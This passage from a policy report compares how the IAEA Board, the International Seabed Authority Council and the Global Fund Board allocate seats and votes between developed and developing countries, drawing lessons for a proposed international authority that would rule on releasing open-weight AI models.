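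A release authority could easily have the same problem. Its founders might promise developing countries a fair share of open seats to get a treaty signed, but the governments that vote later would have no duty to keep that promise. Ghana and Tunisia were at least heard, though when a council rules on a single model, a state that could speak but not vote could only hope to persuade the others.

### South Africa and the seat for Africa

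South Africa was the designated member for Africa and the Middle East from 1957, and for Africa alone after the area split in 1973. It held the seat because of its technology, although its apartheid government had little support on the continent. In 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to reconsider. Its resolution, IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), declared that the apartheid government had no claim to represent Africa and did not cooperate at all with the rest of the continent on nuclear energy.

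South Africa replied that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, source materials and location (IAEA, *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa*, 1976). In June 1977 the Board instead designated Egypt as the most advanced country in Africa. This is hard to explain on technical grounds, because South Africa had run a research reactor since 1965 and a pilot uranium enrichment plant since 1971, according to IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1984).

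South Africa had read the statute correctly, but a seat meant for Africa made little sense if African governments rejected the country holding it. The statute gave the Board no lawful way to pass over South Africa for that reason, so the Board had to pretend that Egypt was more advanced in nuclear technology. A release authority's treaty should provide a lawful way, for instance by letting the states of a region reject the country designated for them.

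South Africa later regained the seat. Its foreign ministry, DIRCO, attributes this to the country's advanced nuclear infrastructure in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. An opinion piece on the Africa Energy Portal warned that Egypt could take the seat once its planned reactors were running. Competition has been milder in Latin America, where Brazil held the designated seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and the other country had an elected seat each time.

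### From 23 seats to 35

The second enlargement followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections. Many of those countries wanted more influence over the body that would inspect them. After two years of competing proposals, the General Conference voted 54 to nine for a Board of 34 members. The change, which took effect in 1973, added ten elected seats, made Africa a separate area and abolished the special seats for producers and for suppliers of technical assistance.

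| Year | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | IAEA members | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 60 | 38% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 103 | 33% |
| 2025 | 13 | 22 | 35 | about 180 | 19% |

Developing countries made their largest gain in 1973, when the share of Board seats filled by designation fell from about half to about a third. They sought more seats in a new proposal by 1977. Africa then had 25 of the agency's 109 members (23%) but 15% of the seats. Countries in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere. Five countries proposed adding three elected seats for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. The United States replied that technology and financial support should count alongside geography.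 Britain doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently, and the discussion continued for years without resolution.

In 1984 the Board did add a designated seat for China, which had just joined the agency. Governors recommended it unanimously and without discussion, and Mayhew contrasts their speed with the seven years already spent on elected seats. The comparison is slightly unfair, because one seat for one obvious candidate raises fewer questions than five seats for two areas. Still, the same pattern could be expected at a release authority, because the other members would have good reason to make room quickly for a country whose companies had just reached the frontier. A group of poorer countries would have much less to bargain with.

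### Attempts to define "most advanced"

If governments could agree on an objective formula, they would not have to bargain over every seat. In 1988 a working group tried dividing seats among the areas by each of six factors: number of member states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, production of source materials and financial contributions. It concluded that adopting any single factor would be futile. The group's only practical result was to open two of the Board's committees to countries not on the Board.

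The next attempt concerned the designated seats. IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995) reports that the Philippines submitted 13 criteria, including research spending, a working regulator and somewhere to store radioactive waste. The Philippines left out the ability to build nuclear weapons because the agency exists to promote peaceful uses. Belgium also submitted a paper. The governments could not agree on any of the criteria and decided to continue designating members in alphabetical order, without ranking them.

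An expert group then worked on the problem for two years and produced a much longer list of indicators under seven headings: reactors, the nuclear fuel cycle, safety, research, medical and industrial uses, international collaboration, and non-proliferation. The group sorted the indicators by how easy they were to assess. Power reactors can simply be counted, and whether a country has an independent regulator is more or less a yes-or-no question. A country's commitment to nuclear disarmament is much harder to measure. Members disagreed about whether financial contributions and non-proliferation belonged on the list.

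Most governments could accept the list of criteria, but they could not agree on the weights. This mattered because weights can change the result. The list includes both a country's total nuclear generating capacity and its capacity per person. A large country with many reactors might lead on the first and a small rich one on the second, and there is no technical reason to prefer either. In 1997 the Board's chairman suggested using the list as a guideline without weights. He combined this with proposals for a Board of 41 members and a fixed list of countries by area, but the package failed.

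### The 1999 amendment and countries without an area

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference adopted an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. It would add more designated seats than elected ones, raising the designated share from 37% to 42%. Belgium had argued in 1985 that no reform stood a chance unless it preserved a "blocking third" on the Board, and under this amendment the designated members would hold well over a third of the seats.

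The amendment has still not taken effect. Two-thirds of all members must ratify it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. The number required rises as the agency gains members, and it grew by 24 between 2007 and 2025, or about 1.3 a year. From 2017 to 2025 the amendment gained eight ratifications, or one a year, so it will never take effect if both rates continue.

The second condition is that the Board and the General Conference must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that places every member in one of the eight areas. Arab governments did not want Israel placed in the Middle East and South Asia before a peace settlement, and the high threshold gave them the protection they had asked for. If all 35 Board members voted, four votes against the list would defeat it. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some told him that even having one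 would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

Without a list, each area group decides for itself whom to admit. A country that no group accepts cannot win an elected seat. In 2023 there were 17 such countries, mostly Pacific islands and states in Central and South East Asia. All except Israel are developing countries. Twelve still had no group in September 2026.

Most IAEA members are admitted to a regional group when they join, but Kazakhstan had to threaten an open contest for a Board seat to get into one. It told the General Conference in 2021 that it had been trying for 30 years. Shortly before the 2025 session, it put itself forward for the Far East's elected seat, competing with the Philippines, which was expecting its turn. After hurried talks on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November.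 None did, and Kazakhstan became the group's eighth member, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA*. The Philippines got the seat.

An AI treaty could avoid both problems. It could assign each country to a region when it joins, for elections only, or adopt the UN's five regional groups, as some governments suggested for the IAEA in 1995. It could also set the number of seats in an annex that members can change by vote, without ratification by national parliaments. Spain proposed in 1982 that the IAEA's Board should grow automatically with the agency's membership.

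### "Most advanced" in AI

A treaty that copied Article VI for a release authority would have to define "advanced" in AI, and the plausible measures favour different countries.

| Measure | Who would probably gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Rich states with cheap energy, including some in the Gulf | A foreign company may own the chips |
| Capability of the models built there | The United States and China | It barely separates the other countries |
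| Researchers working there | Countries that attract skilled migrants | It credits them with people whom others educated |
| Ability to test models | Countries with an established testing institute | An institute can exist mostly on paper |

The United States and China would qualify on any of these measures, but the choice of measure would matter around tenth place and within regions, where countries are closer together. In the Middle East and South Asia, for example, a count of researchers would probably favour India, while computing capacity per person might favour the United Arab Emirates. Both are developing countries on UNCTAD's list, but they would have very different interests in a vote on open weights. Israel would also be a strong candidate if any region admitted it.

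The other regions are harder to predict. Brazil looks likely in Latin America, given its size. In Africa, South Africa would have a good case on infrastructure, but Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria could each point to a measure that favoured them. Singapore and Australia would compete in South East Asia and the Pacific, and if Singapore won, a very rich state would fill a developing country's place. These are guesses, and a country that invested heavily could prove them wrong within a few years.

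Of the four measures, the ability to test models best suits the council's work. Council members would have to judge evidence about a model's dangers, and a country can learn to do that without building a frontier model of its own. Testing ability is also the only measure that a middle-income country could realistically meet by its own efforts. The authority could catch testing institutes that exist only on paper by giving each one a model with known dangerous abilities and checking whether it finds them.

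At the IAEA, the outgoing Board decides which countries are most advanced, so the designated members vote on a list that includes themselves. A release authority should give the technical part of that decision to an independent panel. The panel could set a minimum standard, and each region could then elect its designated member from the countries that met it. Ranking countries instead would draw the panel into the argument over how to weight the criteria, which the IAEA's experts could not settle. This arrangement would also have avoided the Board's difficulty over South Africa. A region where no country met the standard would initially need an exemption and help to build an institute.

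### Whether to have designated seats at all

India, which had warned in 1956 of a colonial situation, accepted the principle of designated seats by 1969. Its delegate agreed that the Board had to combine geographical representation with the continuous participation of the most advanced states. That reasoning is stronger for AI, because a government that might spend years off the council would have little reason to enforce the council's refusals. A guaranteed seat with one vote concedes fairly little to keep such a government involved, and is much less dangerous than a veto. Members who stay for years also learn to interpret the evidence. The seats designated for regions with none of the most advanced states give some developing countries this advantage too, though it is worth less if their diplomats have no technical support at home.

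Critics object that these seats entrench the states that already hold them. In 2015 Iran objected to what it called the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states. Iran has had its own disputes with the Board over inspections, but its description is accurate. In 1969 the United States had also described 11 members as permanent in all but name. The problem would be worse on a release authority, because the states with guaranteed seats would also be home to the companies applying for approval.

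The argument from enforcement justifies a seat for each state whose companies could publish a dangerous model. Today that means the United States, China and perhaps a few others, which is well short of ten. Each seat should lapse unless the independent panel confirms every few years that the country still qualifies. The IAEA's special seats for uranium producers lasted 16 years, and AI is changing too fast for a council to wait that long to revise its seats.

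## The International Seabed Authority Council

The International Seabed Authority is a closer procedural match for a release authority than the IAEA is, because it rules on applications. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters must apply to it. A technical commission examines the application, and a Council of 36 governments decides. Most applicants want nodules, which are lumps of rock on the Pacific floor rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Mining them could permanently damage ecosystems that scientists barely understand, so a wrong approval could be as hard to undo as the publication of a model's weights.

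The 1982 Convention makes the international seabed the common heritage of humankind. This gives countries without a mining industry a legal claim to a say in how the seabed is used. No country has such a claim over another country's AI models. The Authority has 172 member states, plus the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The United States is not a member. So far the Authority has ruled only on exploration. No company has asked it for permission to mine, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Its procedure is therefore untested on mining applications, the decisions that matter most.

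### Five groups and four chambers

The Council's rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which rewrote the Convention's seabed chapter shortly before the Convention took effect. An Assembly of all members elects the Council to four-year terms in five groups of seats. The table lists the 2026 members, taken from the International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026).

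| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large consumers | 4 | States with over 2% of world consumption or net imports of the minerals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| Large investors | 4 | The eight states that have invested most in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals, including two developing states that depend on them | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
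| Special interests | 6 | Developing states, including populous, landlocked, island and least developed ones | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
| Regional seats | 18 | States chosen to balance the regions across the whole Council | 14 developing states, Norway, Poland, Spain, United Kingdom |

The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a chamber, and developing states with special-interest or regional seats together form a fourth. The Agreement does not define "developing state", but 20 of the Council's members belong to this fourth chamber if UNCTAD's list applies. Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom belong to no chamber, so their votes count only in the Council's total.

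The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any chamber can block it. On UNCTAD's list, developing states hold 24 of the 36 seats, including those of China, India, Chile and South Africa, which sit in the three chambers other than the developing states' own. That is exactly two-thirds, so without the chamber veto they could pass any decision by voting together. Italy, Japan and Russia can jointly block them because they are a majority in their chamber, and so can France, Germany and South Korea in theirs.

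The developing states gain little blocking power from having their own chamber. Eleven of its 20 members can block a decision, but any 13 members of the Council can also do so by denying it a two-thirds majority, so the chamber saves them only two votes. A separate chamber would be worth far more on a council where developing countries held only a quarter of the seats, because they could not deny a two-thirds majority on their own. Governments negotiating a release authority should work out how many votes it would take to block a decision with and without a chamber before they accept one as a concession.

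Because of these groups, the Council has also never had to rule on whether China is a developing country. A state may qualify for several groups, but only one group can propose it, and it then votes only in that group. The Authority's lists for 2026 include China as a potential consumer, investor, exporter and developing state with special interests, and China sits with the consumers. A release authority could avoid the same question by creating a group for states whose companies build frontier models.

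Within the system of chambers, the regions have also agreed how to divide the seats. Africa is allotted ten, Asia and the Pacific nine, Western Europe and others eight, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe three. These add up to 37 seats on a Council of 36, so the regions other than Eastern Europe take turns giving up a seat and sending a non-voting member instead. Africa has 4.8 Authority members for each seat, compared with 3.0 for the Western group.

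Governments also share seats by the year. Ten of the 18 states elected in July 2026 promised to hand their seat to another country for part of the term, according to the election decision of the International Seabed Authority (2026). Kenya, for example, will hand its seat to Sierra Leone in 2030. Sharing gives more countries a turn without enlarging the Council, though a delegate who stays for a year has little time to learn how to read a technical file.

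### How the Council rules on an application

An application to explore goes first to the Legal and Technical Commission, which can recommend approval by a simple majority of members voting. The Council's options then depend on that recommendation. The table is based on all 36 Council members voting and on the chambers' 2026 membership.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
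| Reject an application that the commission recommends | 24, including 3 in each four-seat chamber and 11 in the developing states' chamber | Any 13 members, 2 in a four-seat chamber, or 10 in the developing states' chamber |
| Approve an application that the commission does not recommend | 24, with no chamber majority against | Any 13 members, 3 in a four-seat chamber, or 11 in the developing states' chamber |

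A favourable recommendation is therefore very hard to overturn. Thirty-four governments could vote to reject an application and still fail if two of the four governments in the large investors' chamber opposed them, because a 2–2 split is not a majority in that chamber. The rule does not bar the sponsoring state from voting. If the Council reaches no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the application counts as approved, though the Council can extend the period.

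This procedure protects companies from refusal for reasons unrelated to their applications, which makes them more likely to invest in expensive exploration. It also helps small states, since a company that Nauru sponsors has the same claim to approval as one that Germany sponsors. An AI developer from a politically weak country might want the same assurance.

For open weights, though, the presumption in favour of approval would be dangerous. If a release authority copied this rule and put the United States and China in a four-seat chamber, those two could force through any model that the assessors recommended. The rule for applications without a recommendation would suit open weights better, because supporters of a release would have to win enough votes to approve it. The assessors' advice would still influence the council, but a mistake by them would not bind almost every government.

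Rights of appeal also favour applicants. Under the Agreement, disputes over a disapproval go to the Convention's dispute settlement system. The Agreement has no matching provision for approvals, so a state that objected to one would have to rely on the Convention's general procedures. It also does not require a pause before an approved contract takes effect.

Delay can also help a mining applicant. A state whose company plans to apply can demand that the Council finish its mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application without finished rules. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council again failed to finish them in July 2026. Standards for testing AI models could take as long to negotiate, and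 a similar deadline could lead to releases before anyone had agreed how to judge them.

### The Nauru contract

A decision from the same session shows how little discretion the Council has once the commission has approved a request. Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, had held a 15-year exploration contract since July 2011. It asked for five more years in January 2026, the commission recommended the extension, and the Council granted it on 20 July, two days before the contract was due to expire (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

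Meanwhile, a sister company had applied to the US government for rights to the same areas, outside the Authority's system. Costa Rica and Chile argued that a contractor's record of compliance should count in decisions on extensions. France, Germany, Spain and others insisted that the extension must not prejudge an inquiry into contractors' compliance. The Council still approved the extension. Governments that distrusted the applicant had few grounds to refuse, because the 1994 Agreement requires the Council to extend a contract if the company has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but was held up by events beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify mining.

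The company had also taken the Authority to court over the inquiry. On 18 July the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, ordered the Authority to explain to the company and another contractor how the inquiry had come about. Nauru's government welcomed the ruling and the commission's support for the extension, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Nauru held one of the Council seats for developing states with special interests, while many other developing countries wanted a pause in deep-sea mining. Sponsoring applicants can divide developing countries that vote in the same Council chamber. An AI company could likewise seek a sponsor by opening a subsidiary in a small country with a seat.

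### The commission behind the Council

A place on the commission may be worth more than a vote on the Council, because so much depends on the commission's recommendations. Member states nominate candidates and the Council elects them, so developing countries have a more direct say over the experts than they do at the IAEA, where the Director General hires the inspectors. The commission has 41 members. In July 2026, 30 attended in person, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026). If those 30 all voted, 16 could recommend an application, and two governments could then stop the rest of the Council from rejecting it.

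The Council has often avoided choosing between candidates by adding seats. The Convention provides for 15 members, but the Council later elected 24 and then 25, mainly because governments wanted to avoid a vote and accept late nominations, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Procedures for the election in 2016 of the members* (2015). In 2022 the Council reopened nominations for the next term and invited up to seven more candidates: one each from Africa and Asia-Pacific, up to three from Eastern Europe, and up to two from Latin America and the Caribbean. It would elect them if no government objected within five working days (International Seabed Authority, 2022). Governments also seem to treat seats as belonging to particular countries. When a Namibian and a South Korean member resigned in 2026, the Council elected another Namibian and another South Korean.

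Adding seats to the commission has not solved its problems with expertise or regional balance. Singh's *Latest developments in the election of members of the LTC* (2020) found that the commission's range of expertise had not widened as it grew, and that some regional groups had dominated it at the expense of others. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Enhancing scientific expertise at the ISA* (2023) described an overwhelming workload and too little environmental expertise for the commission's duties. Pew lobbies the Authority for stronger environmental protection, but its complaint fits the way members are chosen, because nobody has to check whether the commission has enough ecologists if nearly every candidate gets in.

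One proposal would have capped the number of candidates from each regional group and required each group to offer at least one expert in a field the commission needed. Singh objected that the Convention gives the right to nominate candidates to individual states, not to groups. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by fixing the number of assessors in each field from the start and holding separate elections for biosecurity, cybersecurity and model testing. A limit on the number of assessors from one region would then apply across the three elections. A government could still nominate a weak candidate, but that candidate would have to beat others in the same field.

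Critics also question the commission's independence. In 2022, a fifth of its 30 members worked for mining contractors, according to Mother Jones' *UN Seabed-Mining Watchdog Doing Business “Behind Closed Doors”* (2022). The commission also depends on contractors for much of its data, which the Chr. Michelsen Institute's *Navigating private sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority* identifies as a source of bias. In new industries such as seabed mining and frontier AI, many of the people who understand the work are employed by the companies doing it. A release authority could hardly exclude everyone with industry experience, but it could bar assessors from any case involving a current or recent employer and run its own tests.

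Journalists, environmental groups and the German government have complained about the commission's closed meetings. A release authority would have to keep some information secret, because a detailed public account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen would be dangerous. The assessors could publish their conclusions and let experts from every council member read the full file under supervision. Supervised access would do little for a government with no experts to send. The Institute for China-America Studies' *Beyond the Mining Code* similarly argues that more openness at the Authority is of limited use to developing states that lack the expertise to interpret what they receive.

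Travel costs are another obstacle for commission members from developing countries. A voluntary fund pays for them to attend, and the Authority's finance committee reported in July 2026 that the fund was repeatedly overdrawn. Everyone who asked for help that month received it, but an elected expert's attendance should not depend on donations. A release authority should pay its assessors' costs from its regular budget.

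### What developing countries gave up in 1994

Twelve years after governments adopted the Convention, most industrialised countries had still not joined it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) reported 61 ratifications, almost all by developing countries. The Convention was due to take effect that November, which would have created a seabed regulator without most of the countries that could afford to mine. The 1994 Agreement was an attempt to get those countries to join.

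Developing countries made large concessions in the Agreement. The Convention had provided for the Enterprise, an international mining company that would work on behalf of all countries. Under the Agreement, member states no longer had to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and the Enterprise had to begin through joint ventures. Developing countries that wanted mining technology would have to seek it on commercial terms. The Agreement also removed the Convention's limits on seabed production and replaced the Council's voting rules with the system of chambers.

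The Agreement also contained a safeguard against starting with the wrong members. It could enter into force only after 40 states had accepted it, including at least seven from a list of early investors in seabed mining, five of them developed. This condition is much more useful than the three ratifications needed for China's new AI organisation. The Agreement entered into force in July 1996, and France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom now belong to the Authority. Developing countries therefore got something for their concessions, though not what they most wanted.

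The United States can claim one of the four consumers' seats if it joins, because the drafters reserved that seat for the state that had the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect. As recently as July 2026, Italy promised to give up its seat in that group if the United States joined. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note, attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. That is at best part of the explanation, because the US government signed the Agreement in 1994 but the Senate, where just over a third of members can block a treaty, has never approved the Convention. The Senate could also block a treaty creating a release authority, even if the voting formula favoured the United States.

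### American licences for the international seabed

A largely dormant American law of 1980 allows the government to license seabed mining in international waters. In March 2025 The Metals Company's US subsidiary said it would apply under this law. The following month President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits. The White House's *Executive Order 14285* (2025) cites national security and the need for mineral supplies that foreign adversaries do not control. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

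By October 2026 companies had applied for or received US rights to areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule field in the Pacific, equal in size to about half the area the Authority had designated for mining activities there. The Authority had taken 25 years to issue its licences, while most of the US applications came within 18 months. Companies had complained that they could not plan for mining until the Authority finished its rules, and the delay probably made the US system more attractive.

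The US government told the Authority in July that it had only announced the receipt of applications and had approved none. By the end of September, it had certified The Metals Company's exploration application as ready to proceed, and two conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, had sued to challenge the decision (*Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a ruling on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December. Commercial mining has not begun anywhere, so no company has yet mined through the route the United States has set up around the Authority.

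Developing countries could lose the most. When the Council approves exploration, the Authority sets aside another area for the Enterprise, which is meant to help developing countries take part in mining. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the applications made outside the Authority's system overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of these reserved areas. The African Group, China, Russia and others objected, but in July the Authority's members could not agree even to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion. Votes on the Council gave developing countries no power over a state that had never joined the Authority.

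The Metals Company also used both systems, with one subsidiary holding a contract with the Authority and another applying to the US government. An AI treaty should treat companies under common control as one applicant, so that a developer could lose its approvals and its right to apply if an affiliate published a model that the authority had refused. That penalty would deter only companies that wanted something from the authority, but without it a developer could apply to the council first and publish elsewhere if it was refused.

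Bypassing the authority would do more damage with open weights than with minerals. An American mining permit covers particular areas of seabed, and other governments could refuse to buy the metal. If the United States allowed a company to publish weights that the authority had refused, people in every member state could download them the same day. The AI treaty should therefore take effect only once both the United States and China have ratified it. The Agreement's clause about early investors was too loose, since enough other countries could satisfy it without the United States.

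## The Global Fund Board

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria divides the votes on its Board equally between those who provide its money and those who spend it, and a motion passes only if both sides support it. The Fund, a Swiss foundation founded in 2002, pays for health programmes in poorer countries. Its latest fundraising round raised $12.64 billion against a target of $18 billion, according to Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*. The Seabed Authority's work is closer to a release authority's, because the Fund regulates nobody and can stop paying for a programme that goes wrong. But the Fund has shared power equally for more than two decades, which few international bodies have tried. Its bylaws do not define a developing country, so "developing" here means any country in one of the Board's seven regional constituencies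 for recipient governments.

### Ten votes on each side

Under the bylaws of the Global Fund (2022), the Board has 28 seats, 20 of which carry one vote each. Donors and their private partners have ten votes. The other ten belong to "implementers", the governments and organisations that carry out the programmes or represent the people who need them. The table follows the list in the Global Fund's *Constituencies*.

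| Donor group | Implementer group |
|---|---|
| United States | Eastern and Southern Africa |
| United Kingdom | West and Central Africa |
| France | Eastern Mediterranean |
| Germany | Eastern Europe and Central Asia |
| Japan (with South Korea) | Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Canada, Switzerland and Australia | South East Asia |
| European Commission and several EU states | Western Pacific |
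| Point Seven (including Sweden and Denmark) | NGOs from developing countries |
| Private foundations | NGOs from developed countries |
| Private sector | Communities |

The communities seat goes to someone from an NGO who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. The eight non-voting seats belong to the chair, the vice-chair, the executive director, the World Health Organization, UNAIDS, the World Bank (which holds the Fund's money), a group of partner organisations, and donors that have pledged at least $10 million but have no voting constituency. Developing-country governments have only seven of the 20 votes, because NGOs hold the implementer group's other three, including one for NGOs from rich countries.

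Each constituency decides how to choose its Board member and alternate. Members normally serve for two years. The developing-country NGOs elected a Malaysian member and a Nigerian alternate at a retreat in July 2026 (Developing Country NGO Delegation, 2026). West and Central Africa chose Nigeria's health minister, with the Central African Republic's health minister as alternate. Other regions chose people from outside government. The Global Fund's *Board* lists an independent consultant for Latin America and the Caribbean and a health programme manager at Wan Smolbag Theatre for the Western Pacific. Choosing people from outside government may work well for a health fund, but a consultant cannot commit a government to enforcing refusals, as members of a release authority would have to do.

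The member then casts a single vote for the whole constituency, however much its countries disagree. An undated appeal by the African Constituencies describes how hard this is in Eastern and Southern Africa. When the Board discussed the market for medicines, South Africa wanted to expand production at home. South Sudan had no comparable industry, and its priority was to persuade the Fund to trust its health ministry with grants that only UN agencies had managed. One person had to represent both of them and 20 other countries, and this was only one of about 20 topics at the meeting. The two African constituencies share a bureau, set up in 2012, that gives them technical support. Constituencies on a release authority would need similar offices, with staff who could read a technical file, and the authority's regular budget should pay for them.

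### How the double majority works

The Board tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When everyone attends, that means seven of the ten donors and seven of the ten implementers, so four members of either group can block a motion even if the other 16 voting members support it.

The bylaws count members present rather than votes cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against, but staying away does not. A meeting needs at least six members from each group. If only six implementers attend, four can approve a decision for their group and three can block it. If all ten attend, the seven governments can together approve a decision for the group without the three NGO and community members, who need the support of at least one government to block it.

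*Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (Rivers, 2014) reported that delegations had sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority if they did not get their way. Bernard Rivers, who founded Aidspan, an NGO in Nairobi that monitors the Fund, interviewed more than two dozen people for the paper. He thought the voting rule had been necessary at first to stop rich governments pushing through whatever they wanted, but that everyone now accepted the principle behind it. None of the six organisations he compared with the Fund had such a restrictive rule. He proposed requiring a two-thirds majority of the whole Board instead.

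Under that proposal 14 votes would be enough, so the ten donors and four implementers could override the other six implementers. The Fund has kept the double majority. A release authority would have a stronger reason to use one, because a group that loses a vote on open weights cannot undo the release, while implementers who lose a vote on a grant can try to change the policy at the next meeting.

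The Board can also act without a vote, on a "no-objection basis". An ordinary motion, such as one to approve a grant, passes unless four members of one group object. A motion not to fund something passes unless four members of each of the two groups object, so a refusal is harder to block than a grant. A release authority should also make approvals easier to block than refusals, because it can reconsider a refusal. But it should not treat silence as agreement, or it might approve a dangerous model because a few delegations had not responded.

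The posts of chair and vice-chair alternate between the two groups every three years. According to the Global Fund's *Members*, Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became chair in October 2026, and Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who had worked in the communities and Latin American constituencies, became vice-chair. Their predecessors had ties to Papua New Guinea and Namibia, so donors had backed someone from a developing country for one of the posts, unless the groups set the rule aside. The two officers can make urgent decisions between meetings, and if they disagree, the chair decides alone. The chair of a release authority might need the power to suspend a release in an emergency, but should never be able to approve one.

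### The panel that reviews proposals

The Board decides what to fund, but an independent Technical Review Panel judges the quality of the proposals. In the first two application rounds of the Fund's seventh grant cycle, the panel reviewed 105 requests and recommended $9.68 billion in funding, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *External DCNGO Reflections on 50 Board Meeting Key Outcomes* (2024).

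The bylaws give the Board the power to appoint the panel's members, which it has delegated to its Strategy Committee, according to the Global Fund's *Terms of Reference of the Technical Review Panel* (2025). The secretariat coordinates the search for candidates, and the Fund has advertised for experts, in one case for four-year terms starting in 2017. The bylaws reserve no places on the panel for any region. But the full Board decides on major changes to the panel's mandate, so four implementers can block them. Developing countries have no comparable power over the IAEA's inspectors.

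The Board rarely, if ever, overruled the panel in the Fund's early years. It approved every proposal the panel recommended in the fourth round of grants, as Rivers reported at the time, and did the same in the fifth. A news item on Bizcommunity, apparently from 2008, said that the Board had never rejected a decision by the panel. The Board's practice may have changed since then.

In the fifth round, the Board had to decide when it could afford the recommended programmes, not whether they were sound. In September 2005 it approved some of them only provisionally, because it expected to run short of money. Aidspan reported that the Board confirmed these approvals in December, after seven governments had made new pledges and some older grants had turned out not to need renewal that year. A council ruling on open weights would have no separate funding question to settle. If it followed its assessors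 as faithfully as the Fund's Board did, the assessors would in effect make the ruling.

The Fund's secretariat can move money between a country's grants, but if this materially changes the programme that the panel recommended, the panel has to validate the change. An AI developer that retrains its model after the tests should likewise have to send it back to the assessors, so that it can't release a different model from the one they tested.

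### Two seats for 46 African countries

Sub-Saharan Africa's two constituencies cover 46 countries, 22 in the east and south and 24 in the west and centre. They receive more than 70% of the Fund's money but have a tenth of the votes, and they have asked for at least one more seat. Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues (2025) support the request in *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board*, noting that the two constituencies account for 95% of the world's deaths from malaria, 60% of those from HIV and 33% of those from tuberculosis.

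A third seat would give African governments only 14% of the votes (3 of 21), but it would make it easier for them to block decisions. A two-thirds majority of the 11 implementers would be eight votes, so four members could still block a decision. The African members would need one ally to do so instead of two.

The request has failed at least twice. The Board dropped it quickly in 2014 and asked African governments for a better case. Between October 2023 and July 2024 members discussed it again outside formal meetings, but nobody put it on the agenda. According to Nalugala and colleagues, many members did not want a reform so close to a fundraising round. Donors and NGOs worried about the Board's balance and suggested that the African constituencies make better use of their existing seats, with more support for their bureau.

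Other critics argued that Africans could speak through the NGO and community seats, or that the Eastern Mediterranean seat already covered North Africa. The African constituencies replied, reasonably, that NGOs cannot represent governments and that North Africa's epidemics differ from those further south. The argument for making better use of existing seats is weaker than it sounds, because the Board could strengthen the bureau and add a seat at the same time.

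The case for the seat also has gaps. Most tuberculosis deaths occur outside the two constituencies, so Asian governments could ask for more seats on the same principle. Nalugala and colleagues also argue that another seat would improve health programmes, but the research they cite is mainly about countries running their own programmes rather than voting on an international board. Their best argument is that one delegate cannot represent more than 20 very different countries.

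Recent reforms have dealt with how the Board works rather than who sits on it. Rivers had described meetings with up to 150 people in the room, where a member might wait half an hour to speak. In 2026 the Fund's leaders agreed to limit the size of delegations, then adjusted the limits after constituencies complained, according to the Global Fund's *Report of the Coordinating Group & the Board Leadership* (2026). Smaller delegations save money, but they are hardest on constituencies with many countries and few staff. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) reports that some implementers called for a wider review of the Board's composition at the July 2026 meeting. The Board still had 20 voting members in December.

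### How donors get their seats

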